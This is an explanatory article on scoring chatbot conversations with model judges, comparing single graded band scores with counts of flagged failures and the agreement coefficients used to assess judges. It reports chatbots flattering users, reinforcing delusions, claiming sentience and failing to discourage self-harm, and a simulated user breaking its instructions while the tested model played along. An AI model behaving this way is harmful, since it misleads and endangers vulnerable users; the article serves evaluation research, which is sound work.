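# Scoring generated text with a model judge: one graded score or a count of specific failures

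## What are the two methods, and how is a judge's reliability measured?

A model judge, or LLM judge, is a language model that evaluates text, usually text that another language model wrote. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, to check summaries and translations, and to look for unwanted behaviour in more conversations than people have time to read. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU, score a text by its overlap with a reference text. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) note in *Rating Roulette* that these measures work well for translation when there are several references, but fail on open-ended tasks such as general chat. Human evaluation works for open-ended tasks but is slow and expensive, so developers now use model judges for them.

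A judge works from a rubric, the written instructions on what to look for and how to score the text. Two different kinds of rubric can produce a number for a single text. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check a job application letter. The reply calls the letter one of the finest ever written, corrects two spelling mistakes, praises the user's rare gift for words, suggests a shorter ending, and adds that any employer would be lucky to hire the user.

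With one rubric, the judge gives a band score, a single score for the whole text on an ordered scale with a few levels. The rubric has a level description for each of its four levels of flattery: 1 for none, 2 for excess praise that leaves the advice intact, 3 for praise that crowds out criticism, and 4 for praise in place of advice. The judge gives the reply a 2. With the other rubric, the judge produces a behaviour count by checking each utterance (here, each remark) in the reply and flagging those that flatter. It flags three of the five, so the count is 3, or 0.6 per utterance.

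The band score is ordinal, which means that the order of its levels carries information but the distances between them need not. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2024), which covers ordinal ratings, stresses that the numbers on such a scale are only labels, so any distance between levels is arbitrary. A reply moves from 1 to 2 with one compliment too many, and from 3 to 4 by losing all its useful advice. Nothing in the rubric makes those two steps equal, but averaging the scores of many replies treats them as equal. A count has a natural unit, one more flagged utterance, and no top level. Its steps are numerically equal, though three mild compliments may still do less harm than one shameless one.

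A yes/no checklist falls between the two methods. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, places it at the fine end of a range. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric yields a separate score for each dimension of quality, and an atomic rubric has the judge answer yes or no to each of a set of minimal propositions.

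*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which the question is how a refrigerator moves heat out of its interior. The judge uses a checklist of ten claims that an answer might contain. One answer contains five of them. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small Anthropic model from 2025, well behind the best models of late 2026), ticks those five and a sixth, that the refrigerant passes through an expansion valve, although the answer mentions no valve. The total resembles a count because it adds up separate verdicts, but it also resembles a band score because each verdict concerns the whole text and the total has a ceiling. The total ignores repetition, so a checklist line about flattering the user gets one yes whether the reply contains one compliment or three.

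### Consistent, agreed and right

Repeat consistency is how closely a judge's results match when it scores the same text again with the same rubric. Agreement is how closely the results of two different judges, human or model, match for the same text. Validity is how well a score measures the quality or behaviour its users want to measure. Usage varies in the literature. Haldar and Hockenmaier call repeat consistency "self-reliability". Medical statisticians speak of intra-observer and inter-observer studies, and many of them reserve "reliability" for an instrument's ability to tell objects apart in a given population despite its errors.

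A judge that wrongly ticks the missing expansion valve on every run has perfect repeat consistency. In a small pilot with 20 answers, Zhu's judge returned identical scores in two runs, which makes the coefficient exactly 1.000 however good or bad the judge is. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of model judges that score essays, includes one judge that gave identical scores on repeat runs after the experimenters turned off random sampling. The audit found that judges are generally precise but wrong, each in its own direction. Averaging ten runs of such a judge makes the score more precise but doesn't correct the error.

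Agreement between judges does not establish their reliability either, because two judges can make the same mistake. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents this for a count of failures. The study was meant to measure how often cooperating AI agents asserted falsehoods. Its judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's error. Three capable judges made the same mistake under the same scoring. A better judge would not have helped, because the rubric did not distinguish asserting a falsehood from reporting one.

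Agreement with human labels does not prove that a judge is valid. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verdicts stay the same when only irrelevant features change, such as length or format, and whether they change when quality does. Judges that passed a threshold of 0.90 for steadiness scored 0.945 on that measure but only 0.319 on responsiveness to real changes in quality. In the same study, predictors based only on the surface form of the texts reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public collections, including human votes. A judge could therefore reach a fair part of its agreement with people without attending to quality.

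### The agreement coefficients

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of texts on which two judges give the same label, usually written $p_o$. Its weakness is that two judges who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = 1 - \frac{1 - p_o}{1 - p_e}$$

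$p_e$ is the sum, over all labels, of the share of texts to which judge A gives the label multiplied by the share to which judge B gives it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two judges each go through the same 100 utterances and flag flattery in five of them, but never in the same ones.

| | B flags flattery | B flags nothing | Total |
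|---|---|---|---|
| A flags flattery | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A flags nothing | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The judges agree on 90 utterances, so $p_o = 0.90$. By chance they would both flag an utterance with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and both pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, which gives $p_e = 0.905$. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Their agreement is slightly worse than chance because they never both flagged the same utterance for flattery. If each judge had flagged half of the utterances, with 45 joint flags, 45 joint passes and still ten disagreements, $p_e$ would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

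Behaviour counts constantly have this problem, because most utterances in most conversations do not contain the failure being counted. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a guide to yes/no ratings, recommends measuring agreement on the rare label separately. This measure is twice the number of items both judges flagged, divided by the total number of flags from the two judges. For the table above, it is 0 / 10, or zero.

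The gap between raw agreement and kappa is also wide with real judges and balanced tasks. On MT-Bench, a benchmark in which raters choose the better of two chatbots' replies, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that human raters agreed with each other 82.7% of the time, but a chance-corrected coefficient was only 0.478. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judge models with the same benchmark's reference labels. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Raw agreement can't be converted to kappa by a fixed rule, because the gap varies by benchmark. Averaged over the 21 models, it was 38.6 points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on a second benchmark and 10.2 on a third.

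Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, which wastes information when the labels are levels. If one judge gives a text a 1, a second judge who gives it a 2 has come closer than one who gives it a 4. Weighted kappa attaches a penalty $v_{ij}$ to each pair of levels, and *Analysis of the Weighted Kappa and Its Maximum with Markov Moves* writes it in a form equivalent to this one:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}\, p_{i+}\, p_{+j}}$$

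Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of texts to which A gives level $i$ and B gives level $j$, $p_{i+}$ is the share to which A gives level $i$, and $p_{+j}$ is the share to which B gives level $j$. The fraction is the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Linear weights set the penalty to the number of levels between the two scores, $|i-j|$, and quadratic weights set it to the square of that number.

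Krippendorff's alpha has the same shape:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between scores that different judges, or different runs of one judge, gave to the same text. $D_e$ is the average distance between two scores drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha accepts any number of judges and tolerates missing scores, and the analyst chooses the distance to suit the data. For unordered labels it is 0 or 1. For quantities such as counts it is usually the squared difference. For ordered levels $c$ and $k$, with $c$ below $k$, it is

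$$\delta(c,k) = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

where $n_g$ is the number of scores at level $g$. Two levels thus lie far apart when many scores fall between them, and the same pair of levels can be close together in one collection of texts and distant in another.

The intraclass correlation starts from variance instead of distance. It is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from differences between texts:

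$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{texts}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{texts}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judges}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The middle term in the denominator covers steady differences between judges, such as one judge's leniency. With more than about 20 texts, quadratic weighted kappa estimates the same quantity. Vanbelle and colleagues accept this as common practice but call it questionable for ordinal scales, because a variance assumes equal distances between scale points, which ordinal scales lack. When a single judge scores each text several times, an error that it repeats on every run of a text also looks like a real difference between that text and the others, so the error is counted in the numerator.

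### Why the coefficients of the two methods do not line up

If a study reported a weighted kappa of 0.55 for a four-level flattery score and an alpha of 0.75 for a flattery count, those figures would not show that judges agree better when they count. One reason is that the number of categories affects kappa. If two judges are each right 85% of the time, with all labels equally common and errors spread evenly over the wrong labels, they agree on 74.5% of texts when there are two labels, and kappa is 0.49. With four labels, they agree on slightly fewer texts, 73%, but kappa is 0.64 because chance agreement has dropped from 50% to 25%.

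The choice of distance matters as much. Vanbelle and colleagues work through 33 recordings of fetal heart rate that two experts classified as normal, suspicious or pathological. The experts agreed on 23 and differed by one level on the other ten. Kappa for these data is 0.55 without weights, 0.66 with linear weights and 0.77 with quadratic weights. The observed disagreement is 0.30 in all three cases because the experts never differed by two levels. Chance would produce some two-level disagreements, and linear and quadratic weights count these increasingly heavily, so the expected disagreement rises from 0.67 to 0.88 to 1.30.

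Even the way scale points are grouped can change which judge looks best. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* compares three models' ratings on a five-point scale with expert consensus, after merging the five points into three categories. Raw agreement was almost identical, between 0.506 and 0.518, but weighted kappa was 0.191 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.152 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.076 for GPT-5.2. With different category boundaries, the same ratings gave weighted kappas of 0.450, 0.496 and 0.312, which ranked Gemini first.

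The spread of the texts is the least visible influence on a reliability coefficient and can be the largest. If the error variance is 0.25 and the variance between texts is 1, the intraclass correlation (leaving out differences between judges) is 1 / 1.25, or 0.80. If the same judge scores texts that are more alike, with a variance of 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.50 although the judge's errors are the same size. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court rulings, shows the effect with a graded score and a count. On the form of the summaries, raters gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Yet weighted kappa was −0.11, which alone would make the graded score look worthless, because nearly all the scores sat at one level. A count of citation reasons, whose values were well spread, had a kappa of 0.91 with linear weights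 and 0.85 with quadratic ones.

Zhu isolates the effect in a controlled setting. The test set holds 210 constructed answers to 15 science questions, each with a ten-line checklist like the one about the refrigerator. Because Zhu built the answers by inserting or omitting the claims, the correct verdict on every line is known without any human labelling. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts for 180 answers and erred on 4.72% of the lines. Zhu then computed KR-20, an old coefficient from educational testing for the internal consistency of yes/no items:

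$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of checklist lines, $p_j$ the share of answers with a yes on line $j$, and $s^2$ the variance of the totals. The coefficient was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts. A judge that made no errors would therefore also score about 0.52, so the coefficient does not measure the judge's reliability.

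That near-tie is partly luck, as Zhu admits. Random errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to 0.470, but it stayed higher because Haiku's errors clustered in particular questions and answers. Stronger evidence comes from the simulations, in which Zhu separately varied how much the answers differed in their number of claims and how often the judge erred. At a spread of 0, every answer has the same expected number of claims, while at 0.8 the expected share of claims ranges from 10% to 90%.

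| Spread of the answers | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.007 | −0.011 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.098 | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| 0.4 | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.174 |
| 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.451 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.679 | 0.608 | 0.457 |

A judge with the real judge's error rate can get a reliability score anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on the answers it grades. A judge that makes twice as many errors can also score about the same as a better one, as the last two rows show (0.451 and 0.457). The experiment used one judge and artificial answers that repeat the checklist sentences word for word, so its error rate is weak evidence of how a judge would perform on harder material. KR-20 also measures consistency between checklist lines, not between judges. But the dependence on spread follows from the arithmetic, and it also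 holds for the intraclass correlation and quadratic weighted kappa.

Some researchers nevertheless treat such coefficients as measures of the judge's ability. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) takes a reliability of 0.7 to mean that 70% of the variance reflects true differences in quality, and treats low values as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. The first interpretation is a fair description of a variance ratio, but Zhu objects that the second attributes to the model a number that depends partly on the sampled texts. Coefficients can still be compared between judges that score the same texts on the same scale, because the spread in quality is the same for each judge, although clustered errors can inflate the worse judge's coefficient.

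A band score and a behaviour count use different scales even on the same texts, so a fair comparison has to test how well each predicts the same outcome, such as an expert's ranking of the texts or a pass/fail decision. If that isn't possible, Vanbelle and colleagues advise researchers to report an uncorrected measure, such as raw agreement or the average distance between scores, alongside any chance-corrected one, together with the distribution of the scores. Where correct verdicts exist, error rates describe the judge more directly than any of these measures. On Zhu's answers, Haiku marked 10.4% of the absent claims as present and missed 0.1% of the present ones, a difference that the 0.52 does not show.

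## How does each method turn a conversation into a number, and what does it lose?

A 20-turn conversation can run to several thousand words, and both methods reduce it to one number. Both lose information while the judge reads and in the arithmetic afterwards, but they lose different information.

### One score for the whole transcript

In a band-score pipeline, the judge reads the full transcript and returns the number of the level description that fits it best. The judge weighs the good turns against the bad ones in that single step. If a chatbot gives a user sound advice for fifteen turns and then blatantly flatters them for five, the judge must decide how much the good turns offset the bad ones. The rubric can include a rule for this, such as grading the worst stretch. Without one, two judges can give different scores even if both read the transcript correctly.

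*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an Anthropic tool that scores transcripts this way. A researcher first describes a behaviour, such as delusional sycophancy, in which a chatbot validates and worsens a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of bringing the conversation back to reality. One model invents scenarios that might provoke the behaviour, a model plays the user in each scenario, and a judge rates each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the tested chatbot showed the behaviour. Ten levels are a lot for a band score, and Gupta and colleagues merge them into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10) when they compare the judge with human labels.

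Bloom's headline figure is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. For $N$ conversations with scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$ it is

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[r_i \geq 7]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The published benchmarks use 100 conversations per suite and three suites for each pairing of model and behaviour. The judge is Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025.

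The elicitation rate doesn't show how far scores lie from the cutoff. Suppose one chatbot scores 7 in three conversations and 1 in the other seven, while another scores 10 in three and 6 in the other seven. Both have an elicitation rate of 30%, although their average scores are 2.8 and 7.2. Bloom can also report the average, but that doesn't show how spread out the scores are. Ten scores of 5 have the same average as five 1s and five 9s, but the elicitation rates are 0% and 50%.

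A suite from Bloom's validation gives an idea of how many conversations this can affect. The researchers instructed a Claude model to display a quirk called contextual optimism. Of its conversations, 24% scored between 7 and 9 and 60% scored between 1 and 3. The other 16% probably scored between 4 and 6, in which case they counted the same as 1s in the elicitation rate.

A threshold still has advantages. The share of conversations above a cutoff depends only on the order of the levels, so unlike an average, it does not assume equal steps between them. It also measures how often conversations go badly wrong, which is useful in practice. Gupta and colleagues say they care more about the judge's accuracy at the extremes than across the whole scale. On 40 transcripts they labelled by hand, Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, and the judge and humans agreed most consistently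 in the low and high groups.

That finding is less reassuring about the cutoff, which lies on the border of the medium group, where a single point changes the result. When the researchers ran each of 50 scenarios five times, scores also varied most in the scenarios with middling averages, because small differences in the exchange could raise or lower them.

Since Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's alignment assessment of every Claude model has included Petri, a related tool in which a judge scores whole simulated conversations for misaligned behaviour. Developers can keep some of the lost detail beside the score. In Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a later reimplementation of Bloom, the explanation of each score links to the messages that support it. The score alone doesn't show where the trouble started, but a reader can find out by following the links.

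### Flags, strengths and a division by turns

In a counting pipeline, the judge makes many small judgments and a program combines them arithmetically. Paech's *Spiral-Bench* (2025) uses this method to test how chatbots treat a suggestible user who may drift into delusion. The language model Kimi K2 plays the user. A program splits each finished conversation into chunks of chatbot turns and sends every chunk to a judge with a list of nine behaviours. The four protective behaviours are pushback, de-escalation, redirection to safer topics and suggestions to seek help. The five risky ones are escalation, flattery, reinforcement of delusions, claims of consciousness and harmful advice. The judge records each incident with an intensity, and the program averages the results for each behaviour.

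The public leaderboard reduces these averages to a single safety score. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the benchmark runs 30 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-5 as the judge, then converts a weighted average of all the behaviours into a score from 0 to 100. GPT-5 itself scored 87 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. Because the score combines protective and risky behaviour, a chatbot that often flatters and often pushes back can get the same score as one that rarely does either.

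*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) is an audit with human graders, based on Spiral-Bench. It used 14 of the benchmark's conversation openings, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and the beginnings of mania. Each was tried on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the ordinary chat website and the API (the interface for programmers), producing 56 conversations of 20 turns, or 1,120 replies. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for eight of Spiral-Bench's nine behaviours, leaving out claims of consciousness.

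For each incident, GPT-5 had to copy a snippet of at most 140 characters from the reply, assign it to a behaviour and rate its strength as 1 (mild), 2 (moderate) or 3 (strong). A reply could contain several incidents of one behaviour, or none. Since nobody divides the reply into utterances beforehand, the grader also has to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. "Few people would have noticed that, and fewer would have dared to ask" could count as one instance of flattery or two. Sometimes two labels fit the same words. One research assistant described a sentence in which ChatGPT-5 both redirected the user and reinforced the delusion.

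The audit's main measure is mean behaviour intensity. Let $s_{b,t,c}$ be the strength of behaviour $b$ in turn $t$ of conversation $c$, summed over the flags if the turn has more than one. For a chatbot $m$ with $C$ conversations of $T$ turns, the formula averages first over turns and then over conversations:

$$\bar{s}_{b,m,c} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_{b,t,c}, \qquad \bar{\bar{s}}_{b,m} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\bar{s}_{b,m,c}$$

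In the audit, $T$ is 20 and $C$ is 14 for each pairing of model and interface, and the main results average the two human graders. The measure has no fixed maximum. ChatGPT-4o, accessed through the API, reached an intensity of 6.59 for reinforcing delusions. No single flag adds more than 3, so its replies must have averaged more than two such flags each.

Severity weighting merges how often the chatbot flattered with how badly, and nobody can separate the two without the original flags. Kirgis and colleagues write that ChatGPT-5 on the chat website averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn, but their figure of 0.78 is an intensity, not a frequency. It could come from 78 mild flags in 100 turns or from 26 strong ones.

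The weights are also a value judgement. On a scale of 1 to 3, one strong incident counts as much as three mild ones. Each flag is then a small band score, and the formula treats its levels as evenly spaced. Evaluators of machine translation make the same choice when they weight major errors against minor ones.

To measure how well the graders agreed, Kirgis and colleagues computed Pearson correlations between the graders' intensities for each turn. They did this for each of the eight behaviours, for the total of the four positive ones, and for the total of the four negative ones.

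| Turn-level intensity | Two humans | Human 1 and GPT-5 | Human 2 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight behaviours, pooled | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Positive and negative totals | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Help referral only | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Sycophancy only | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Harmful advice only | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A reply that gives a crisis line number is easy to recognise, but identifying flattery and harmful advice takes far more judgment. Overlapping labels made grading harder still. When one research assistant flagged escalation or harmful advice, the other often marked the same words as reinforcement of a delusion. Because all three labels are negative, swapping one for another doesn't change the combined total, which probably explains part of its higher correlation. However, readers can't see from the total what the chatbot did wrong.

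GPT-5's intensity scores correlated better with each human's than the two humans' scores did with each other. This advantage largely disappears when measuring agreement only on whether a behaviour occurred in a turn, where Cohen's kappa was 0.444 and 0.408 between GPT-5 and the two humans, and 0.415 between the humans. The humans were undergraduates with limited training, not clinicians, so these figures do not establish that GPT-5 was right. Correlation also ignores differences in leniency, because two graders would correlate perfectly even if one always gave double the other's score.

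The graders disagreed about single turns, but the audit's main comparisons came out the same whichever grader the researchers used. Random disagreements partly cancel out over the 280 replies for each pairing of model and interface, but systematic false flags do not.

The final average can hide a few very bad conversations. For escalation, ChatGPT-5 on the chat website had a mean intensity of 0.28, but the standard deviation across its 14 conversations was 0.44. Intensity can't fall below zero, so a spread that large means some conversations escalated far more than the mean suggests. Bloom's threshold works better here because it gives the number of conversations that went badly.

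### What counts as one unit

The audit counts incidents and divides by turns. Other designs flag each behaviour at most once per message, so the judge doesn't have to decide where an incident ends. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind evaluation of this kind, covering 14 human-like behaviours such as claiming a body, expressing feelings or showing empathy. A simulated user held 960 five-turn dialogues with each of four chatbots, which gave 4,800 messages per chatbot.

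A simple program counted first-person pronouns. For the other 13 behaviours, three judges (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, all 2024 models far behind the best of late 2026) answered yes or no for every message. Each judge answered three times, and its most frequent answer was its vote. A behaviour counted as present if at least two judges voted yes. The final score is the share of messages with each behaviour. A message that expresses empathy five times adds no more to that share than a message that does so once, and a two-to-one vote counts as much as a unanimous one.

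Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether these shares matter to users. They instructed one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to behave in a human-like way often and another to do so rarely, and had 1,101 people talk to one or the other. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, people rated the first version 4 on average and the second 3.25. This is good evidence that the count is valid, but only for a large difference that the researchers created on purpose.

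DelusionEval, a Stanford-led evaluation, puts a graded score inside a count. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, took 589 stretches of conversation from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. At each user message, the tested chatbot receives the real conversation up to that point and writes a reply. GPT-5.1 then judges the reply for one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming a unique connection with the user. It extracts quotes that show the behaviour and gives a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly the reply shows it. A program converts the score to yes or no and computes

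$$S_a = \frac{\sum_{h}\sum_{u=1}^{U_h} \mathbf{1}[r_{a,h,u} \geq \tau_a]}{\sum_h U_h}$$

where $r_{a,h,u}$ is the score for behaviour $a$ in the reply to user message $u$ of conversation stretch $h$, $U_h$ is the number of replies in that stretch, and $\tau_a$ is the behaviour's cutoff.

The cutoff is 5, 7 or 9, depending on the behaviour. Moore and colleagues took these values from earlier work that had chosen them to maximise precision, the share of flags that human labels confirm. A reply that scores 8 for professing friendship to the user does not count, while one that scores 5 for facilitating violence does, so the rates of two behaviours are not directly comparable. On human-labelled messages for the same 16 behaviours, GPT-5.1 matched the human majority 79.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.509.

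| Evaluation | What the judge assesses | Verdict on each unit | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom (Gupta and colleagues) | Whole conversation | 1 to 10 | Share of conversations scoring at least 7 |
| Audit (Kirgis and colleagues) | Incident within a reply | Strength of 1 to 3 | Summed strength per turn |
| Human-like behaviours (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Chatbot message | Yes or no, by majority | Share of messages |
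| DelusionEval (Moore and colleagues) | Reply to one user message | 0 to 10, converted to yes or no | Share of replies |

A share of replies cannot exceed 100%, and common behaviours come close to that limit. In the original transcripts that Moore and colleagues selected, 97.9% of the replies contained positive affirmation of the user. That figure could hardly have risen even if the chatbot's praise had become twice as lavish. A count of incidents would have kept rising, but it is biased by length, because a long reply has more room for incidents than a short one. Spiral-Bench stores the length of the replies in each chunk, so an analyst could divide the count by characters instead of turns.

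The DelusionEval formula pools all replies, so longer conversations count for more, whereas the audit's formula gives every conversation the same weight. Suppose a chatbot claims to be sentient in 45 of its 90 messages in one conversation, and in none of its ten messages in each of nine others. The pooled rate is 45 out of 180, or 25%, while the average of the ten conversations' rates is 5%.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the study of 19 users that supplied DelusionEval's list of behaviours, found that chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and that such messages were much more common in longer conversations. The pooled figure therefore describes the messages well but would overstate the rate in a typical conversation.

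### Four conversations about a bakery

Suppose a user spends 20 turns with a chatbot on a plan to leave a salaried job and open a bakery. In conversation A, ten replies open with a small compliment, such as "Great question", and the advice is sound throughout. In conversation B, the first 16 replies contain no flattery. Then the user asks whether to sign a ten-year lease. Over the last four turns, the chatbot gives one small compliment, and three times it praises the user's rare instinct for business instead of going through the risks.

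The audit gives a mild flag a strength of 1 and a strong flag a strength of 3. Conversation A has ten mild flags, so its total is 10. Conversation B has three strong flags and one mild one, so its total is also 10 (3 × 3 + 1). Both have an intensity of 0.5 per turn.

A judge using the four-level flattery rubric from the job application example would give A a 2, because the praise leaves the advice intact. It might well give B a 4, the level for praise in place of advice. But the level descriptions refer to the whole text, so a judge that weighs B's 16 useful replies against its ending could give it a 3 or even a 2. The band score separates A from B only if the judge gives enough weight to the ending.

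In two more conversations about the same plan, C and D, the chatbot's advice is sound, but it gives three small compliments in C and twelve in D. Both conversations deserve a 2 by the level descriptions, even though D's count is four times C's.

| Conversation | Flags | Summed strength | Strength per turn | Turns with flattery | Likely band score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten mild | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 50% | 2 |
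| B: three strong, one mild, at the end | 4 | 10 | 0.50 | 20% | 4, possibly lower |
| C: three mild | 3 | 3 | 0.15 | 15% | 2 |
| D: twelve mild | 12 | 12 | 0.60 | 60% | 2 |

Whether A or B is the worse conversation depends on the scoring method. A is worse by a plain count or a share of turns, the two tie on the weighted sum, and B is probably worse by the band score. The tie depends on giving a strong incident a weight of 3. B would total 7 with a weight of 2 and 16 with a weight of 5.

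The band score is more useful here for finding out whether a user got dangerous advice. But a developer who has trained a chatbot to flatter less would prefer the count, because the band score stays the same despite the improvement from D to C.

Dividing by the number of turns can also lower the intensity just because a conversation is longer. If the user in B went on to discuss paint colours for another 20 turns and the chatbot stopped flattering, the intensity would fall from 0.50 to 0.25, although the advice on the lease would be just as bad.

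### Timing and patterns across turns

A and B differ in timing as well as severity, and the audit includes two real models whose timing differed. On the chat website, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 had almost the same intensity of help referral, 0.81 and 0.85. But ChatGPT-4o's referrals started high, peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's started low and increased until near the end. A research assistant wrote that in one conversation, ChatGPT-4o recommended professional help in the first five turns and began to escalate rapidly after about turn 7.

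Kirgis and colleagues argue that help referrals should increase as a user persists in a delusion, and by that standard ChatGPT-5's course is the better one. The curves are based on only 14 conversations per model, and the standard errors of the two averages are large (0.37 and 0.27), so the exact turn of each peak means little. But the example shows that two models can have nearly equal totals and follow opposite courses.

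Because behavior can change over a conversation, a per-turn rate also depends on where the test stops. The two ChatGPT models on the chat website escalated and reinforced delusions to a similar degree in the first few turns, but diverged sharply in the second half. A five-turn test would have shown little difference between them.

Moore and colleagues found a similar dependence over much longer stretches of conversation. They tested GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. In the standard test, 30.0% of its replies failed to discourage self-harm. The figure was 41.1% when another 350 messages of earlier conversation came first.

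Ibrahim and colleagues report that for nine of their 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in turns 2 to 5. This is a good reason to test more than one turn, but it doesn't establish that the behaviours become more likely as a conversation goes on. Those are four of the five turns, so a rare behaviour that was equally likely in every turn would first appear there about 80% of the time. The transitions between turns are better evidence of a pattern, because a message with human-like behaviour was more likely than one without it to be followed by more of it in the next turn.

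All of these findings come from counts, because each flag keeps its position in the conversation until someone adds the flags up. An analyst who still has the flags can compute a rate for each quarter of the conversation. In the bakery example, the rates would be about 0.5 in every quarter for A, and 0, 0, 0 and 2 for B. If the judge returned only a band score of 4, the analyst would have to read or judge the transcript again to find out when the flattery began.

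Whole-transcript judges have an advantage with behaviours that exist only across turns. One of the quirks in Bloom's validation is "increasing-pep", in which a chatbot becomes more cheerful and energetic as a conversation goes on. Each reply may be acceptable on its own, and a count of cheerful replies would be the same if the chatbot had started exuberant and calmed down. Gupta and colleagues' judge, which read the whole conversation, rated models instructed to display the quirk about six points higher on average than unmodified ones. The gap shrank to one point when GPT-5 played the user, because those conversations barely brought out the behaviour. Flags marked with their positions in the conversation could reveal the same trend, but only to an analyst who knew to look for it.

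Both methods miss some failures unless the rubric lists them. In one of the audit's conversations, ChatGPT-5 repeatedly urged the simulated user, played by Kimi K2, to seek help. The user finally reported calling the 988 crisis line, then described riding in an ambulance with the paramedics and arriving at the hospital, all while apparently chatting in real time. Kimi K2 had broken its instructions not to pretend to do things in the real world, and ChatGPT-5 went along with the story, responding positively throughout.

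Each message is possible, since a person can type in an ambulance, but the sequence as a whole is hard to believe. Kirgis and colleagues treat the case as a failure of grounding in reality. None of the audit's eight labels covers that failure, but encouraging someone to accept medical care fits its protective labels. A band-score judge would be given the whole sequence, but with a rubric about helping users in crisis, it might give the conversation a top score because the user ended up in hospital.

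## What happened when human coders used both methods?

Psychotherapy researchers were scoring conversations both ways long before language models could judge text. A standard instrument is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor draws out a client's own reasons for making a change such as drinking less, instead of arguing for the change. Researchers testing the method need to know whether counsellors actually practised it, so trained coders score recordings of the sessions.

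The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2014) has coders produce two kinds of result from the same recording, preferably from a random 20-minute segment. One kind is a set of four global scores, each graded from 1 to 5. They rate the counsellor on encouraging talk in favour of change, avoiding dwelling on reasons against it, partnership, and empathy. Each level has a description and a list of examples. For empathy, a 1 means the counsellor pays little or no attention to the client's perspective, and a 5 means the counsellor grasps even what the client has not yet put into words. Coders start at 3 and move up or down based on their overall impression, without adding up separate elements.

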